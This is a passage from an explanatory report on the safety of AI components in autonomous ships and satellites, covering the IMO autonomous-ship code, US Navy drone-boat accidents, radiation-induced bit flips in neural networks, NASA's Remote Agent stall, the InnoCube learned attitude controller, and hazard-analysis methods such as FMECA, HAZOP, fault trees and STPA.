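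The code is more specific about the transfer itself. Only one location may have control at a time, and both the ship and the control centre must indicate which one it is. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, work immediately and be independent of that system. The radio connection should keep its full capacity after any single failure, and if it degrades too far, the ship should enter a fallback state. AI that detects intruders in a control centre's network may help protect this connection, but it can also make mistakes. If a centre approved to operate one ship takes on a second, the authorities may need to review the approval.

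All this assumes that somebody knows a handover is necessary. A network that misses a boat gives no warning, so the operator has to notice the boat unprompted, possibly in the same glare-filled pictures. People are not good at this. *When appearance and motion disagree* cites an experiment in which two-thirds of operators on a simulated surveillance-camera watch missed a conspicuous event in the area they were watching. Experienced staff did no better than novices. The experiment didn't involve steering a ship, so it doesn't show how long a handover takes, but it casts doubt on IMO's expectation that remote operators will always be "able and prepared" to take over.

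### The US Navy's drone-boat accidents

During a US Navy test of autonomous drone boats off California in July 2025, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported it in August. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), one boat was adrift and the other approached at high speed.

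A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

Everything public about the causes comes from one person, who spoke to Reuters anonymously. This person attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. It helps to take the three kinds of cause separately:

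- **Software.** The evidence is strongest for the collision, because officials were working on a glitch at the time. It is unclear whether the glitch caused the stall.
- **Communication.** The breakdowns were between pieces of software, possibly from different suppliers. This need not mean that a radio link failed.
- **Human error.** Reuters gives no details. The error could have been a wrong command, a poor test plan or a decision to leave the autonomy software active during the tow.

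We also don't know why the moving boat failed to avoid the stationary one. A boat adrift has no wake, so a detector like those Wang and colleagues tested might have missed it, but there is no evidence that this happened. The collision-avoidance function may have been off or missing, or may have reacted too late. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind its product, and the pause doesn't show that its software was at fault.

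The OECD's incident monitor lists both accidents under the title *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025). The listing's machine-written summary attributes them to "AI-related malfunctions". Reuters's source mentioned neither AI nor a learned component, so the failed component should again be recorded as "unknown".

### Sorting software failures for risk analysis

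Risk analysts need more precise categories than "software glitch". Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues, in *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*, developed some at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). They divide a program into functions, such as "obtain data", and ask how each function can fail. Their answers fall into four groups:

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
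|---|---|---|
| Function | The processing itself | The function skips a step or mishandles an error it has detected |
| Interaction | The connection to other functions, files or databases | It calls the wrong function next |
| Timing | When, how often or for how long an output arrives | An output arrives late, or when nothing requested it |
| Value | The content of the output | A number is too high or frozen, or has the wrong format |

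Thieme and colleagues separate these failure modes from their causes, such as faulty memory, and from their effects, such as a crash of the whole program. Earlier lists often mixed the three, much as Microsoft's list of machine-learning failures did.

They tried the method on a program of about 1,000 lines that helps the operator of an underwater robot avoid collisions. One of its functions queries a database twice a second for the robot's position and orientation and for any nearby obstacles. A risk analyst and one of the program's developers recorded 36 possible failures for this function alone. For example, the function could deliver position coordinates in the wrong order or accept a missing value as valid. The obstacle list could also freeze, so that the display shows clear water when there is an object to the robot's left. They recorded heading errors of 15 and 30 degrees separately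 because the risks may differ.

Under this scheme, the sudden acceleration in the Navy's tow accident would be a timing failure if the software issued a command nobody had requested, or an interaction failure if a valid command went to the wrong boat. Investigators would have to establish which it was, because the remedies would differ.

The scheme also suits neural networks fairly well, because analysts don't need to look inside a function to describe how its output can be wrong. If the function misses a boat, for example, its output list has too few elements. The categories give analysts a starting point for hazard analyses such as FMECA (failure modes, effects and criticality analysis) and STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which connect a missed boat to a collision. But Thieme and colleagues had conventional software in mind, and their categories would not lead an analyst to ask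 whether boats without wakes were rare in the training data.

### Barker's collision-avoidance example

Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, start with the training data. They apply a 2024 report by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) to a hypothetical ship whose neural network identifies objects in camera images. The report sorts AI by how far developers can show that it is safe:

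- **Class 1:** existing functional-safety standards are enough. Many rule-based systems belong here.
- **Class 2:** those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that fill the gap.
- **Class 3:** no known set of methods is enough. An example is a controller that continues to learn while it operates in an open environment.

Barker and colleagues put the ship's network in Class 2 because it doesn't learn at sea and because radar provides a second source of information. They give it Level A1 because it can make decisions without human approval. They then work through one property, which they call specifiability. Developers have to specify how much data they need and which objects, weather, places and backgrounds the data must cover. Developers also need written rules for labelling the images, a minimum number of annotators and independent checks of random samples.

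This turns a vague demand for good data into items an auditor can check. But the example contains no numbers, such as how many images of small boats are enough or how many boats the network may miss. A data set could also satisfy every item and still show nearly all its boats with wakes, because "wake" isn't on the list. Someone would have to suspect that the network might use wakes to recognize boats before the specification could rule that out.

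The Class 2 rating also deserves some caution because it relies partly on radar as a backup. High waves can hide a small boat from both radar and camera, in which case the ship may have no backup for detecting it.

Barker and colleagues recommend introducing autonomy in stages. At first, a person would approve decisions and the ship would operate only within narrow limits. Developers would relax these restrictions as evidence accumulates. This is sensible if, during the early stages, they record what the network missed as well as what the person corrected.

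### The IMO code and the classification societies

The code, which covers cargo ships, took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument, according to U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several governments' delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, according to the main part of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The committee's December 2026 session is due to plan an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry report how the voluntary code works in practice.

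IMO's announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships*, describes the code as meant for "AI-enabled" and remotely operated ships, but the code's chapter on software doesn't mention AI or machine learning. The same principles apply to a neural network and a hand-written autopilot. Each needs a defined operational design domain and testing throughout its life, and developers should prevent unintended bias. Software should also be "transparent and explainable" in all its decisions, which is much easier to achieve with a hand-written planner than with a neural network.

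IMO's standard for autonomous ships is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. It sets no maximum error rate for a detector and no maximum probability of collision. Aviation's limits on the probability of failure per flight hour are much easier to turn into requirements for a single component, but a similar limit would be hard to justify at sea without reliable figures on how often human lookouts miss small boats.

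The code does set out clearly what should happen when something fails. If fog disables the camera but the ship can continue safely on radar, it is in a *degraded state*. If the ship can no longer stay within its *operational envelope*, the limits for the ship as a whole, it should enter a fallback state that its designers chose. A ship that has left the envelope without reaching a fallback state is in an *unsafe state*, the code's closest equivalent to a hazardous state.

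The fallback depends on a person or a system noticing the problem. Each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its design domain, so a glare sensor might trigger the fallback in time. But the network could also miss a boat in good light because the boat has no wake. In that case the ship is still within the limits of its design domain, and by the code's definitions it may still be in normal operation.

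Classification societies, private organisations that write technical rules for ships and inspect them, do much of the detailed work. Their joint requirements for computer-based systems are among the standards the code refers to for software quality. Some societies also grade autonomy. According to Barker and colleagues, Lloyd's Register has a scale from AL0 to AL6, and the Norwegian society DNV distinguishes modes from remote control to full autonomy. These grades describe how people and software divide the work, so a high grade isn't evidence that the detector is good. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the American society ABS, writes that the industry's focus has moved from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. That makes the handover problem more pressing, because more ships will depend on an operator ashore.

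The code's most useful provision for future investigators is that ships should store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the automated decisions. Investigators could then check whether the network missed a boat, the fusion program merged it with another or the planner chose a bad turn. But the code doesn't apply to warships, so it would not have required such records from the Navy's drone boats.

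## What can go wrong when AI runs on a satellite?

A satellite's operators can't send an engineer to find out why a component failed, as a ship's owner can. They can communicate with the satellite only by radio, and a pass over the ground station may last 12 minutes or less. Between passes, the onboard software has to handle any problems without help from the ground.

Most AI in spaceflight still runs on the ground, according to the *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the body through which European space agencies and companies write common standards. The handbook lists health monitoring, attitude control, vision-based navigation and image processing among the possible uses of AI in space. Attitude is the direction a satellite points. An attitude controller keeps the satellite from tumbling and turns its cameras and antennas towards their targets, as the University of Würzburg explains.

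### Lost data and lost satellites

Many errors lose data without endangering the satellite. For example, a neural network on an Earth-observation satellite may mistake snow for cloud and delete the picture. Errors in other functions can put the satellite itself into a hazardous state.

| Function | Example of a wrong output | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Image sorting | Deletes a usable picture | Lost data |
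| Fault detection | Misses a failing battery | Lost power |
| Attitude control | Turns the solar panels away from the Sun | Lost power and radio contact |
| Visual navigation | Overestimates the distance to a target | Collision, debris |
| Collision avoidance | Orders a needless manoeuvre, or none | Spent propellant, or collision and debris |

A satellite that loses pointing has some time to recover. If it uses 20 watts and its battery holds 80 watt-hours, it can run for four hours without sunlight, which may give operators two or three passes in which to intervene. Safe mode can extend that time, but it can't replace propellant that has been used. A collision also endangers other satellites, because the fragments stay in orbit.

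### How radiation changes a network's answer

A charged particle that passes through a chip leaves a trail of electric charge. If enough charge collects in a memory cell, the cell flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Engineers call this a *single-event upset*. The cell still works but holds the wrong value.

*Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents a fault-tolerant AI chip for satellites, gives typical rates of bit flips in memory. In low orbit, each bit flips about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ times a day. In geostationary orbit, which is much farther out, each bit in one commercial type of memory flips about 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ times a day when the Sun is quiet, and an extreme solar event can briefly raise the rate to 10⁻² a day. A network with 10 million weights of 8 bits each occupies 80 million bits. At these rates, it would average one flip every 25 days in low orbit and about one every three days in geostationary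 orbit, but about nine per second at the peak of an extreme event.

A bit flip in an intermediate result affects only one calculation, but a flip in a stored weight can distort every answer until that weight is rewritten. In a control loop, errors from a flipped intermediate result are more likely to fade, while errors from a flipped weight are more likely to build up.

Most bit flips have no significant effect. The flipped bit may represent only a tiny part of the number. Many units in a network output zero whenever their input is negative, so a change from −3 to −5 has no effect. A later unit may add up hundreds of values, only one of which is wrong. A classifier's answer changes only if a different class ends up with the highest score.

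The exceptions depend on how the computer stores the number. A standard 32-bit number has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a whole number *E*, and 23 bits for a fraction *F*. Its value is

(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F).

For a weight of 0.5, *s* and *F* are zero and *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. A single flip can have very different effects:

| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
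|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, practically zero |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

In the last row, *E* becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷. Its product with almost any input is far larger than everything else the unit adds up. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −1 and 1, so each such weight has one bit in 32 that can cause this when flipped. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites earlier work in which single flips in the most significant bits of the weights could make a network's output nearly random.

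Many chips for satellites would store weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which limits the damage from a flipped bit. These numbers run from −128 to 127, so one flip can change a weight by at most 128. The chip adds up the products in a 32-bit register, where one flip can change the sum by more than a billion, but it then limits the result to the 8-bit range before passing it on.

### What error correction and triplicated computing can catch

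Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each piece of data. A common code repairs one flipped bit per piece and detects two. If the memory regularly rewrites the repaired data, flips don't accumulate. The code can fail when one particle flips several neighbouring bits, which becomes more common as chips get smaller. It also doesn't protect numbers while the processor is multiplying and adding them.

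Triplicated computing covers that gap by running the same calculation on three copies of the circuit and using the answer that at least two of them share. This needs roughly three times the hardware or time. The vote fails if the bit flip is in something that all three copies share. For example, if they read the same corrupted weight, they all produce the same wrong answer. *Safe-NEureka* warns that a fault in a shared unit such as the scheduler can reach many processing elements at once. The vote also misses mistakes learned in training, because all three copies make them (a common-cause failure).

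### Fault injection and beam tests

Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance*, simulated bit flips to measure how often they matter. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, to recognise types of land in satellite pictures, and flipped one randomly chosen bit during each classification. They removed the least useful channels from each network in ten steps, until a fifth were left, and injected 102,600 of these faults at every stage.

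Fewer than 0.3% of the bit flips turned a right answer into a wrong one. The smaller networks were more sensitive to each flip, but they needed less than a fifth as many calculations as the originals, so radiation had less time to cause a flip. For ResNet-18, the two effects roughly cancelled out. MobileNetV2 failed a third to half as often as ResNet-18.

Without any radiation, the networks misclassified 2% to 3% of pictures, or about 900 an hour at the ten pictures a second that Vinck and colleagues assumed. They also assumed one radiation upset per hour of full use, which would add at most one mistake in about two weeks. This hardly matters for sorting pictures. But ordinary mistakes tend to involve difficult or unfamiliar pictures, while an upset can produce a confident wrong answer to an easy one. A filter that only checks whether a picture resembles the training data would miss that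 error.

The 0.3% figure also holds only under the simulation's conditions. Vinck and colleagues assumed that error correction protects the main memory, so they left out lasting bit flips in the weights stored there. They also ignored particles that flip several bits. Small changes in a classifier's scores can leave its answer unchanged, but a network that outputs a distance or a wheel command lacks this tolerance.

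Other researchers have looked at the hardware more closely:

- *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) simulates an 8-bit AI chip down to its individual storage elements. A particle beam shows that an output is wrong, but a simulation makes it much easier to follow how the fault got there.
- *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) injects several flips per calculation, but assumes that hardware protects the circuits that direct the calculation.
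- *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a real beam test. The researchers exposed a chip to neutrons while it classified handwritten digits, and regularly copied out its memory to find flipped bits. They used the measured sensitivity of the chip to set the rate of flips in later simulations.

All this evidence comes from simulations and ground tests, not from a satellite that was lost because radiation changed a neural network's output.

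### Remote Agent: a good plan that stalled

The best-documented failure of an AI system in space involved Remote Agent, which in May 1999 was given control of Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft built to test new technology. The failure had nothing to do with radiation or neural networks. Remote Agent had three main parts: a planner that searched for a schedule that met the mission's goals, an executive that turned the schedule into commands, and a diagnosis program that worked out which devices had failed.

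*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how Remote Agent took control of the DS1 spacecraft on a Monday morning. It planned its own activities, pointed the camera at asteroids, made a new plan after a simulated switch failure and started the ion engine. About 20 hours in, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop.

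The executive had stalled because two of its threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, were each waiting for an event that only the other could provide. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, trace this to a gap between when a thread checked for new events and when it went to sleep. A thread that found nothing new would sleep until the next signal, but if that signal came during the gap, the thread missed it and went on waiting.

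This timing was so unlikely that the fault had never appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level tests. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* reports about 3,000 earlier runs on Earth. Yet in 1997 Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive, using a program that systematically tries every order in which threads can run. They had suggested combining the check and the wait into a single uninterruptible step.

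The planner, the AI component in the strict sense, had produced a workable plan. The fault was in the hand-written code that carried it out. The team had found the planner's own weaknesses before the flight. It sometimes ran out of time while searching for a plan, partly because its tests assumed that the spacecraft could turn within 20 minutes, while some turns took over an hour. After the flight scenario was redesigned, the planner would still have failed to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times, so the team prepared procedures for that case.

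The stall did not appear to endanger the spacecraft. But an engine left running uses propellant and changes the course, so the same fault could have been more serious just before a close encounter. Controllers could switch off Remote Agent with a single command, and so could the spacecraft's own fault protection. The team ended the run and designed a new six-hour one, which Remote Agent carried out that Friday, meeting the remaining objectives. The team had written a fix but did not send it, because it had barely been tested and they trusted it less than the existing program, which rarely failed.

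### InnoCube: a neural network turns a satellite

According to *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a learned controller first turned a satellite in orbit on 30 October 2025. An earlier European project had planned something similar, but its full learned control was tested only in simulation and on the ground. The Würzburg team used InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that turns by speeding up or slowing down three small wheels. Speeding up a wheel in one direction turns the satellite in the other.

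Once a second, a neural network receives 39 numbers, including the pointing error and the wheel speeds, and outputs a command for each wheel. The team trained it entirely in simulation, using reinforcement learning. To prepare it for differences between simulation and orbit, they varied conditions such as how hard the satellite was to turn, by up to 15% per axis.

Before the flight tests, the team asked what a bad controller could do. Its main worry was a spin faster than 20 degrees per second, which could strain the antennas, disturb radio contact and reduce solar power. They built what they call a *safety cage* around the network:

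- The software cut the network's commands down to a maximum wheel acceleration.
- It also limited the wheels to 1,500 revolutions per minute on two axes and 700 on the third.
- A separate module compared the satellite's measurements with the limits and could switch the controller off.
- No unsupervised experiment lasted longer than 15 minutes.

The wheel limits greatly restrict how fast the satellite can spin, but the separate check of its spin is still necessary for its long axis. The published figures for the wheels and the satellite imply that a wheel speeding up from rest to 1,500 revolutions per minute can turn InnoCube at about 12 degrees per second. The satellite is much easier to turn around its long axis, where even 700 revolutions per minute can produce about 24 degrees per second.

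After a shutdown, InnoCube can fall back on drifting because the solar panels on all its long sides collect enough power even while it tumbles. A satellite that has to face the Sun would need a working second controller.

In the tests, the satellite settled to within 1 degree of its target on every axis under the network's control. In one series on 17 December, seven turns took between 44 and 96 seconds, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulation. The real wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, a delay the simulation had not included. InnoCube's ordinary controller came within 1 degree of the target in only three of seven turns, but its designers had needed far less accuracy and had not tuned it for that level of precision.

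These errors are relative to the satellite's own estimate of its motion. InnoCube had no accurate outside reference, such as a star-tracking camera, so a slow drift in its motion sensors would not have appeared in the results. The safety cage never had to intervene, which is encouraging for the network, but the experiments therefore didn't show how well the cage would stop a failing network.

### Approaching another object

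A spacecraft a few metres from another one cannot safely fall back on drifting. In an example from ECSS, a network on a spacecraft estimates the distance to its target from images. If the network overestimates the distance, the spacecraft brakes too late. The proposed check is a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines predicted motion with new measurements to calculate a range in which the distance should lie.

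Suppose the spacecraft is 20 metres away and approaching at 0.1 metres per second. Ten seconds later, the filter predicts a distance of 19 metres, give or take half a metre. If the network reports 25 metres, the software raises an alarm and can ignore the network or back the spacecraft away. An error that grows by a centimetre per second is harder to catch, especially if the filter also uses the network's estimates, because its predictions then drift with them.

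In the debris-removal case that Farrell and colleagues describe, engineers wrote 20 requirements for grasping a target, including that the arm must touch it in the right place without a collision. In ground tests, runtime monitors caught faults that the engineers had deliberately injected, and the physical test rig revealed limitations that had not appeared in simulation.

### When two satellites avoid each other

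Collision avoidance adds a second decision-maker, and two systems that both work correctly can cancel out each other's efforts to avoid a collision. In an invented example, two satellites from different operators follow circular orbits at an altitude of 550 kilometres and will cross paths in 48 minutes, half an orbit from now. Each operator relies on its own tracking data, which contains small errors, and each predicts that its own satellite will pass 50 metres above the other.

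Each system commands a climb because it predicts that climbing will widen the gap. A push of about 8 centimetres per second raises a satellite by 300 metres half an orbit later, so both systems now predict a comfortable gap of 350 metres. But both satellites climb by the same amount and arrive equally late, so they use propellant without widening the gap.

If either satellite had stayed put, the other's manoeuvre would have worked. This can happen without a failure or a learned component in either system, because software can predict orbits with ordinary physics and choose a manoeuvre by a fixed rule. Making one system more accurate would not solve the problem. The operators need a rule about which satellite moves, or a way to share their planned manoeuvres in time. A rule can also fail if each system assigns the move to the other satellite, and the same can happen between two ships when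 one of them must give way.

A learned planner could make coordination harder if the other operator has difficulty predicting its choices. This is plausible, but the example above is a thought experiment, not evidence that such an encounter has happened.

### What the European handbook asks for

The ECSS handbook gives guidance on machine learning for all software except the most critical, category A. Software belongs in category A if its failure could be catastrophic and nothing else would compensate for it. With a suitable backup, the same function falls into category B. The backup can be hardware, a procedure for the operators or other software, but backup software must itself meet category A requirements. The handbook therefore advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". For example, a neural network that guides a spacecraft towards its target could be acceptable, but its backup could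 not be a second network.

It recommends that developers:

- examine how each module can fail and what this would do to the whole system
- put a safety cage around the network if a failure could end the mission or do worse
- check whether switching to the backup could itself lead through an unsafe state
- record inputs and outputs when the cage rejects an answer, and keep earlier versions of the network for comparison.

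The effort needed to prevent an error depends on the error's direction. In the handbook's example of a Moon lander, a network estimates the height above the surface, and this estimate determines when the engines fire. Firing too early wastes fuel, while firing too late destroys the lander, so the designers should concentrate on preventing late firing. They might run a less precise conventional calculation alongside the network and give that calculation more weight near the ground.

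The handbook is advice, and each project still sets its own rules. ECSS (2025) includes a separate machine-learning standard in its chart of documents, and an ESA project aims to extend the handbook with trials in fault detection, visual navigation and Earth observation. The handbook's list of failure modes includes incorrect values but leaves out environmental effects, which ECSS expects projects to handle separately, as they do for conventional software. A developer who relies only on the list could therefore overlook what happens when a particle flips the top exponent bit of a weight.

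## How is an AI failure traced in a hazard analysis?

A list of failure modes, such as the one in the ECSS handbook, shows how a component might go wrong, but not what the vehicle will do as a result. Engineers use hazard analysis to work that out, ideally while they can still change the design. Depending on which established method they use, they start from a faulty part, a deviation from the design, an accident, a command or an attack.

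An invented case shows how they differ. The 150-metre cargo ship from the earlier timing example is travelling at 14 knots towards a small fishing boat that is drifting, with no wake. To clear the boat, a turn has to be ordered at least 528 metres away from it. The neural network that searches the camera images does not report the boat. The ship enters a hazardous state when it comes within 528 metres of the boat and no turn has been ordered.

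### FMECA: one row per failure

Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) works upward from the parts. The US military introduced it in 1949, and NASA used the method during the Apollo programme. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA*, a guidance page for safety engineers, analysts ask how each component can fail, what might cause this and what the effects could be. They also ask how serious the failure is, how anyone would detect it and which safeguards exist. They write the answers in a table, with a row for each failure mode. The row for the missed boat might look like this, with scores from 1 to 10 and 10 as the worst:

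| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The network does not report a small boat |
| Possible causes | Few boats without wakes in the training images; glare |
| Effect on the ship | It holds its course and may hit the boat |
| Severity | 9 |
| Probability | 4 |
| Detectability | 8 (hard to notice in time) |
| Risk priority number | 9 × 4 × 8 = 288 |
| Countermeasures | More training images of drifting boats; a check against radar |

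This row differs most from a typical one in its detectability score. In the Ministry's example of a ship's ballast system, a blocked seawater inlet keeps the tanks from filling. Valve indicators and level gauges reveal the problem, and three other inlets can take over. When the AI misses a boat, the failure is latent, so no gauge reacts to it.

The probability score is also hard to justify. An engineer can look up how often a type of valve jams, but a score of 4 for the network might be right on a ferry route and far too low on a fishing ground. The analyst can split the row into "misses a boat without a wake" and "misses a boat in glare", but only after suspecting that wakes and glare affect detection.

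The priority number looks more precise than it is. The scores are *ordinal*, meaning they give the order of the grades but not the distance between them, so 8 is worse than 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying such scores can produce arbitrary rankings. Suppose another row covers the opposite error, in which the network mistakes waves for boats and the ship turns needlessly. It scores 5 for severity, 10 for probability and 6 for detectability, giving a product of 300, which ranks above the missed boat. If the team had scored "deaths likely" as 10 instead of 9, the missed boat would score 320 and rank first, with no change to the ship itself.

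Some standards number severity in opposite directions. The most severe class is 1 in the US military standard 1629A and 5 in the British standard BS 5760. A shipbuilder who merges tables from two suppliers has to check which way each scale runs.

FMECA is best at showing whether a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and the UK Ministry of Defence describes this as its primary use. But analysts generally consider failures one at a time, so they may overlook dangerous combinations. The Ministry also notes that most accidents involve people or outside influences, which are not usual failure modes in an FMECA table. The example of the missed boat involves both, because a remote operator might still see the boat and the sun might blind the camera.

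### HAZOP: asking with guide words

An FMECA covers only the failures that analysts think of. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, helps them search for failures more systematically. A team of experts divides the system into *nodes*, each with a function, and lists each node's important attributes. The team then combines every attribute with *guide words* such as "no", "late" or "other than". Each combination describes a possible deviation from the design, and the team discusses its causes, its consequences and what could be done about it.

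In the ship's case, one node is the list of vessels that the network sends to the fusion program:

| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The list omits the boat | The ship holds its course |
| Late | The boat appears on the list at 500 metres | The ship turns too late |
| Other than | The list shows the boat as a buoy | The planner passes too close |
| Part of | The list gives the boat's direction but no distance | The fusion program cannot match it to a radar echo |
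| As well as | The list also shows a wave as a boat | The ship may turn towards the real boat |

Failing to detect a boat ("no") and detecting it too late ("late") can lead to the same collision but need different remedies. Fixing a missed detection may require new training data, whereas fixing a late one may require a faster computer or a lower confidence threshold.

HAZOP's guide words were chosen for pipes and valves, and they don't lead an analyst to ask how a network learned to miss boats. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* therefore extends HAZOP to three levels in a method called HILLS. Analysts examine the whole system, then the network's development, and finally the inside of the network. HILLS redefines some guide words, so that "less" means too little data instead of too little liquid. It also adds words such as "wrong", "incomplete", "perturbed"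 (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label).

Their own example is an underwater vehicle that has to find its dock. Applied to the ship, the three levels might produce these causes:

- At the system level, "no data" could mean that salt has covered the lens.
- At the development level, "less data" could mean that the training set contains few drifting boats. "Wrong label" could mean that the people who marked the images overlooked small boats, and "incapable" that some boats were too blurred to mark.
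- Inside the network, "wrong extracting" could mean that a layer discards the boat's outline.

Rough arithmetic makes the last cause plausible. If the camera spreads 1,920 pixels over 60 degrees, a boat 6 metres long at a distance of 2,800 metres is about 4 pixels wide. Many networks contain pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping one value from each block of pixels. If these layers reduce the image's width eightfold, the boat is about half a pixel wide.

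HILLS calls problems at the two lower levels *latent hazards*, because they cannot cause an accident until they affect the vehicle. The method is weakest at connecting these hazards to the vehicle. Analysts look for matching guide words, such as "no", so "no localisation" during development might explain "no action" by the vehicle. On the ship, "no drifting boats" in the data would match "no detection", but analysts could miss the connection if a colleague had written "less data" instead. The researchers concede that the choice of words is subjective and that the matching works only in ideal cases. They also sketch a network of probabilities to connect the levels, but its numbers are only illustrative.

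Some of the proposed remedies are also incomplete. One is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above "X", but the researchers give no value for X. They also suggest that a hazard appearing at several nodes may deserve higher priority, but the number of nodes where it appears depends partly on how finely the team divided the system.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* replaces guide words with questions about six properties of an AI system's output:

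- **Accuracy:** how likely is an acceptable response?
- **Bias:** do the unacceptable responses follow a pattern?
- **Variability:** does the same input always produce the same response?
- **Stability:** how much does a small change in the input alter the response?
- **Uncertainty:** how does the system handle and report confidence?
- **Robustness:** does performance decline gradually near the limits of the design domain?

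The question about bias is the most useful for the missed boat, because a team that sorted the network's misses by type of boat could discover that most of the missed boats had no wake, even if nobody had suspected it. Analysts then trace each failure upstream to its causes and downstream to its effects, and check whether later steps dampen or amplify it. For example, a fusion program that keeps a track alive for a few seconds dampens the effect of a boat flickering in and out of the list, but doesn't help with a boat that never appears there.

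### Fault trees: which failures have to coincide

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction from an FMECA. The analyst starts with the hazardous state and works downward, asking at each step what would have to be true for it to occur. If causes are joined by *or*, any one of them is enough, and if they are joined by *and*, all of them have to occur together.

For the ship, the top of the tree is "with a boat in its path, the ship passes the last turning point without ordering a turn". This requires *both* of the following:

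- The software orders no turn, because of *at least one* of these:
  - No sensor reports the boat: the network misses it, *and* radar doesn't show it, *and* it sends no AIS signal.
  - The fusion program merges the boat with another vessel.
  - The planner has the correct track but orders no turn.
- The remote operator orders no turn.

Analysts use such a tree to find the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that produce the hazardous state. In one of this tree's three sets, the network, radar, AIS and operator all fail to detect the boat. The other two sets have only two events each: a mistake by either the fusion program or the planner, and the operator's failure to step in. Because fewer events have to coincide, the fusion program and the planner look like weaker points than the network.

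That conclusion depends on the four events being independent, and they are not. A small wooden boat may send no AIS signal and return only a weak radar echo. A low sun can prevent the network from detecting the boat and also degrade the images on the operator's screen. Together, these two ordinary conditions could defeat all four layers at once. Such a common cause appears in the tree only if the analyst adds it.

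A classic fault tree also has no obvious place for a network that works as trained but was trained too narrowly. Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* describes a Siemens method that adds *deficiencies* to the tree, each consisting of a weakness and the condition that triggers it. For the ship, the weakness is that the network relies on wakes, and the trigger is a boat without one. Siemens tried the method on a small rover that uses ultrasonic sensors and a camera network to brake for pedestrians. The analysis covered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop.

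In some cases, Zeller found it better to show the weakness and the trigger separately. That would help here, because engineers can remove the weakness by retraining the network but can only avoid the trigger by keeping the ship away from places where boats drift. At the time of the case study, Siemens had no way to assign probabilities to deficiencies, so the tree could show which combinations were dangerous but not how likely they were. Calculating their likelihood requires an error rate for the network.

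For *Fault Tree Analysis and Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2023), Martinez, Eguia and colleagues searched for published work that applied fault trees and FMECA to systems with AI. They found 24 primary sources, spread over many kinds of safety-critical systems and functions, and concluded that the proposed approaches needed more evidence from evaluations. Developers will keep using both techniques for AI because supervisory authorities recommend or require them, but so few sources on such varied systems give little basis for deciding which adaptation to trust.

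### STPA: accidents in which nothing breaks

With the methods described so far, the analyst looks for something that goes wrong in a component. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every component works as specified. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* quotes the method's handbook, which states that unsafe interactions can cause an accident even if no component has failed. In STPA, the analyst treats safety as a control problem and asks which commands could be dangerous, and when.

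The analyst first names the losses and hazards. Here the loss is a collision, and the hazard is a ship that passes the last turning point without turning. The analyst then draws the *control structure*, which shows what each person or component controls. On this ship, the planner sends turn orders to the autopilot, the autopilot moves the rudder, and the remote operator can overrule both. Information flows back from the cameras, radar and AIS through the network and the fusion program to the planner. The planner acts on its list of tracks, which may differ from what is on the water.

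Next, the analyst looks for *unsafe control actions*. As *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains, no command is unsafe in itself, only in a particular context. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, list the four standard types, which look like this for the order to turn:

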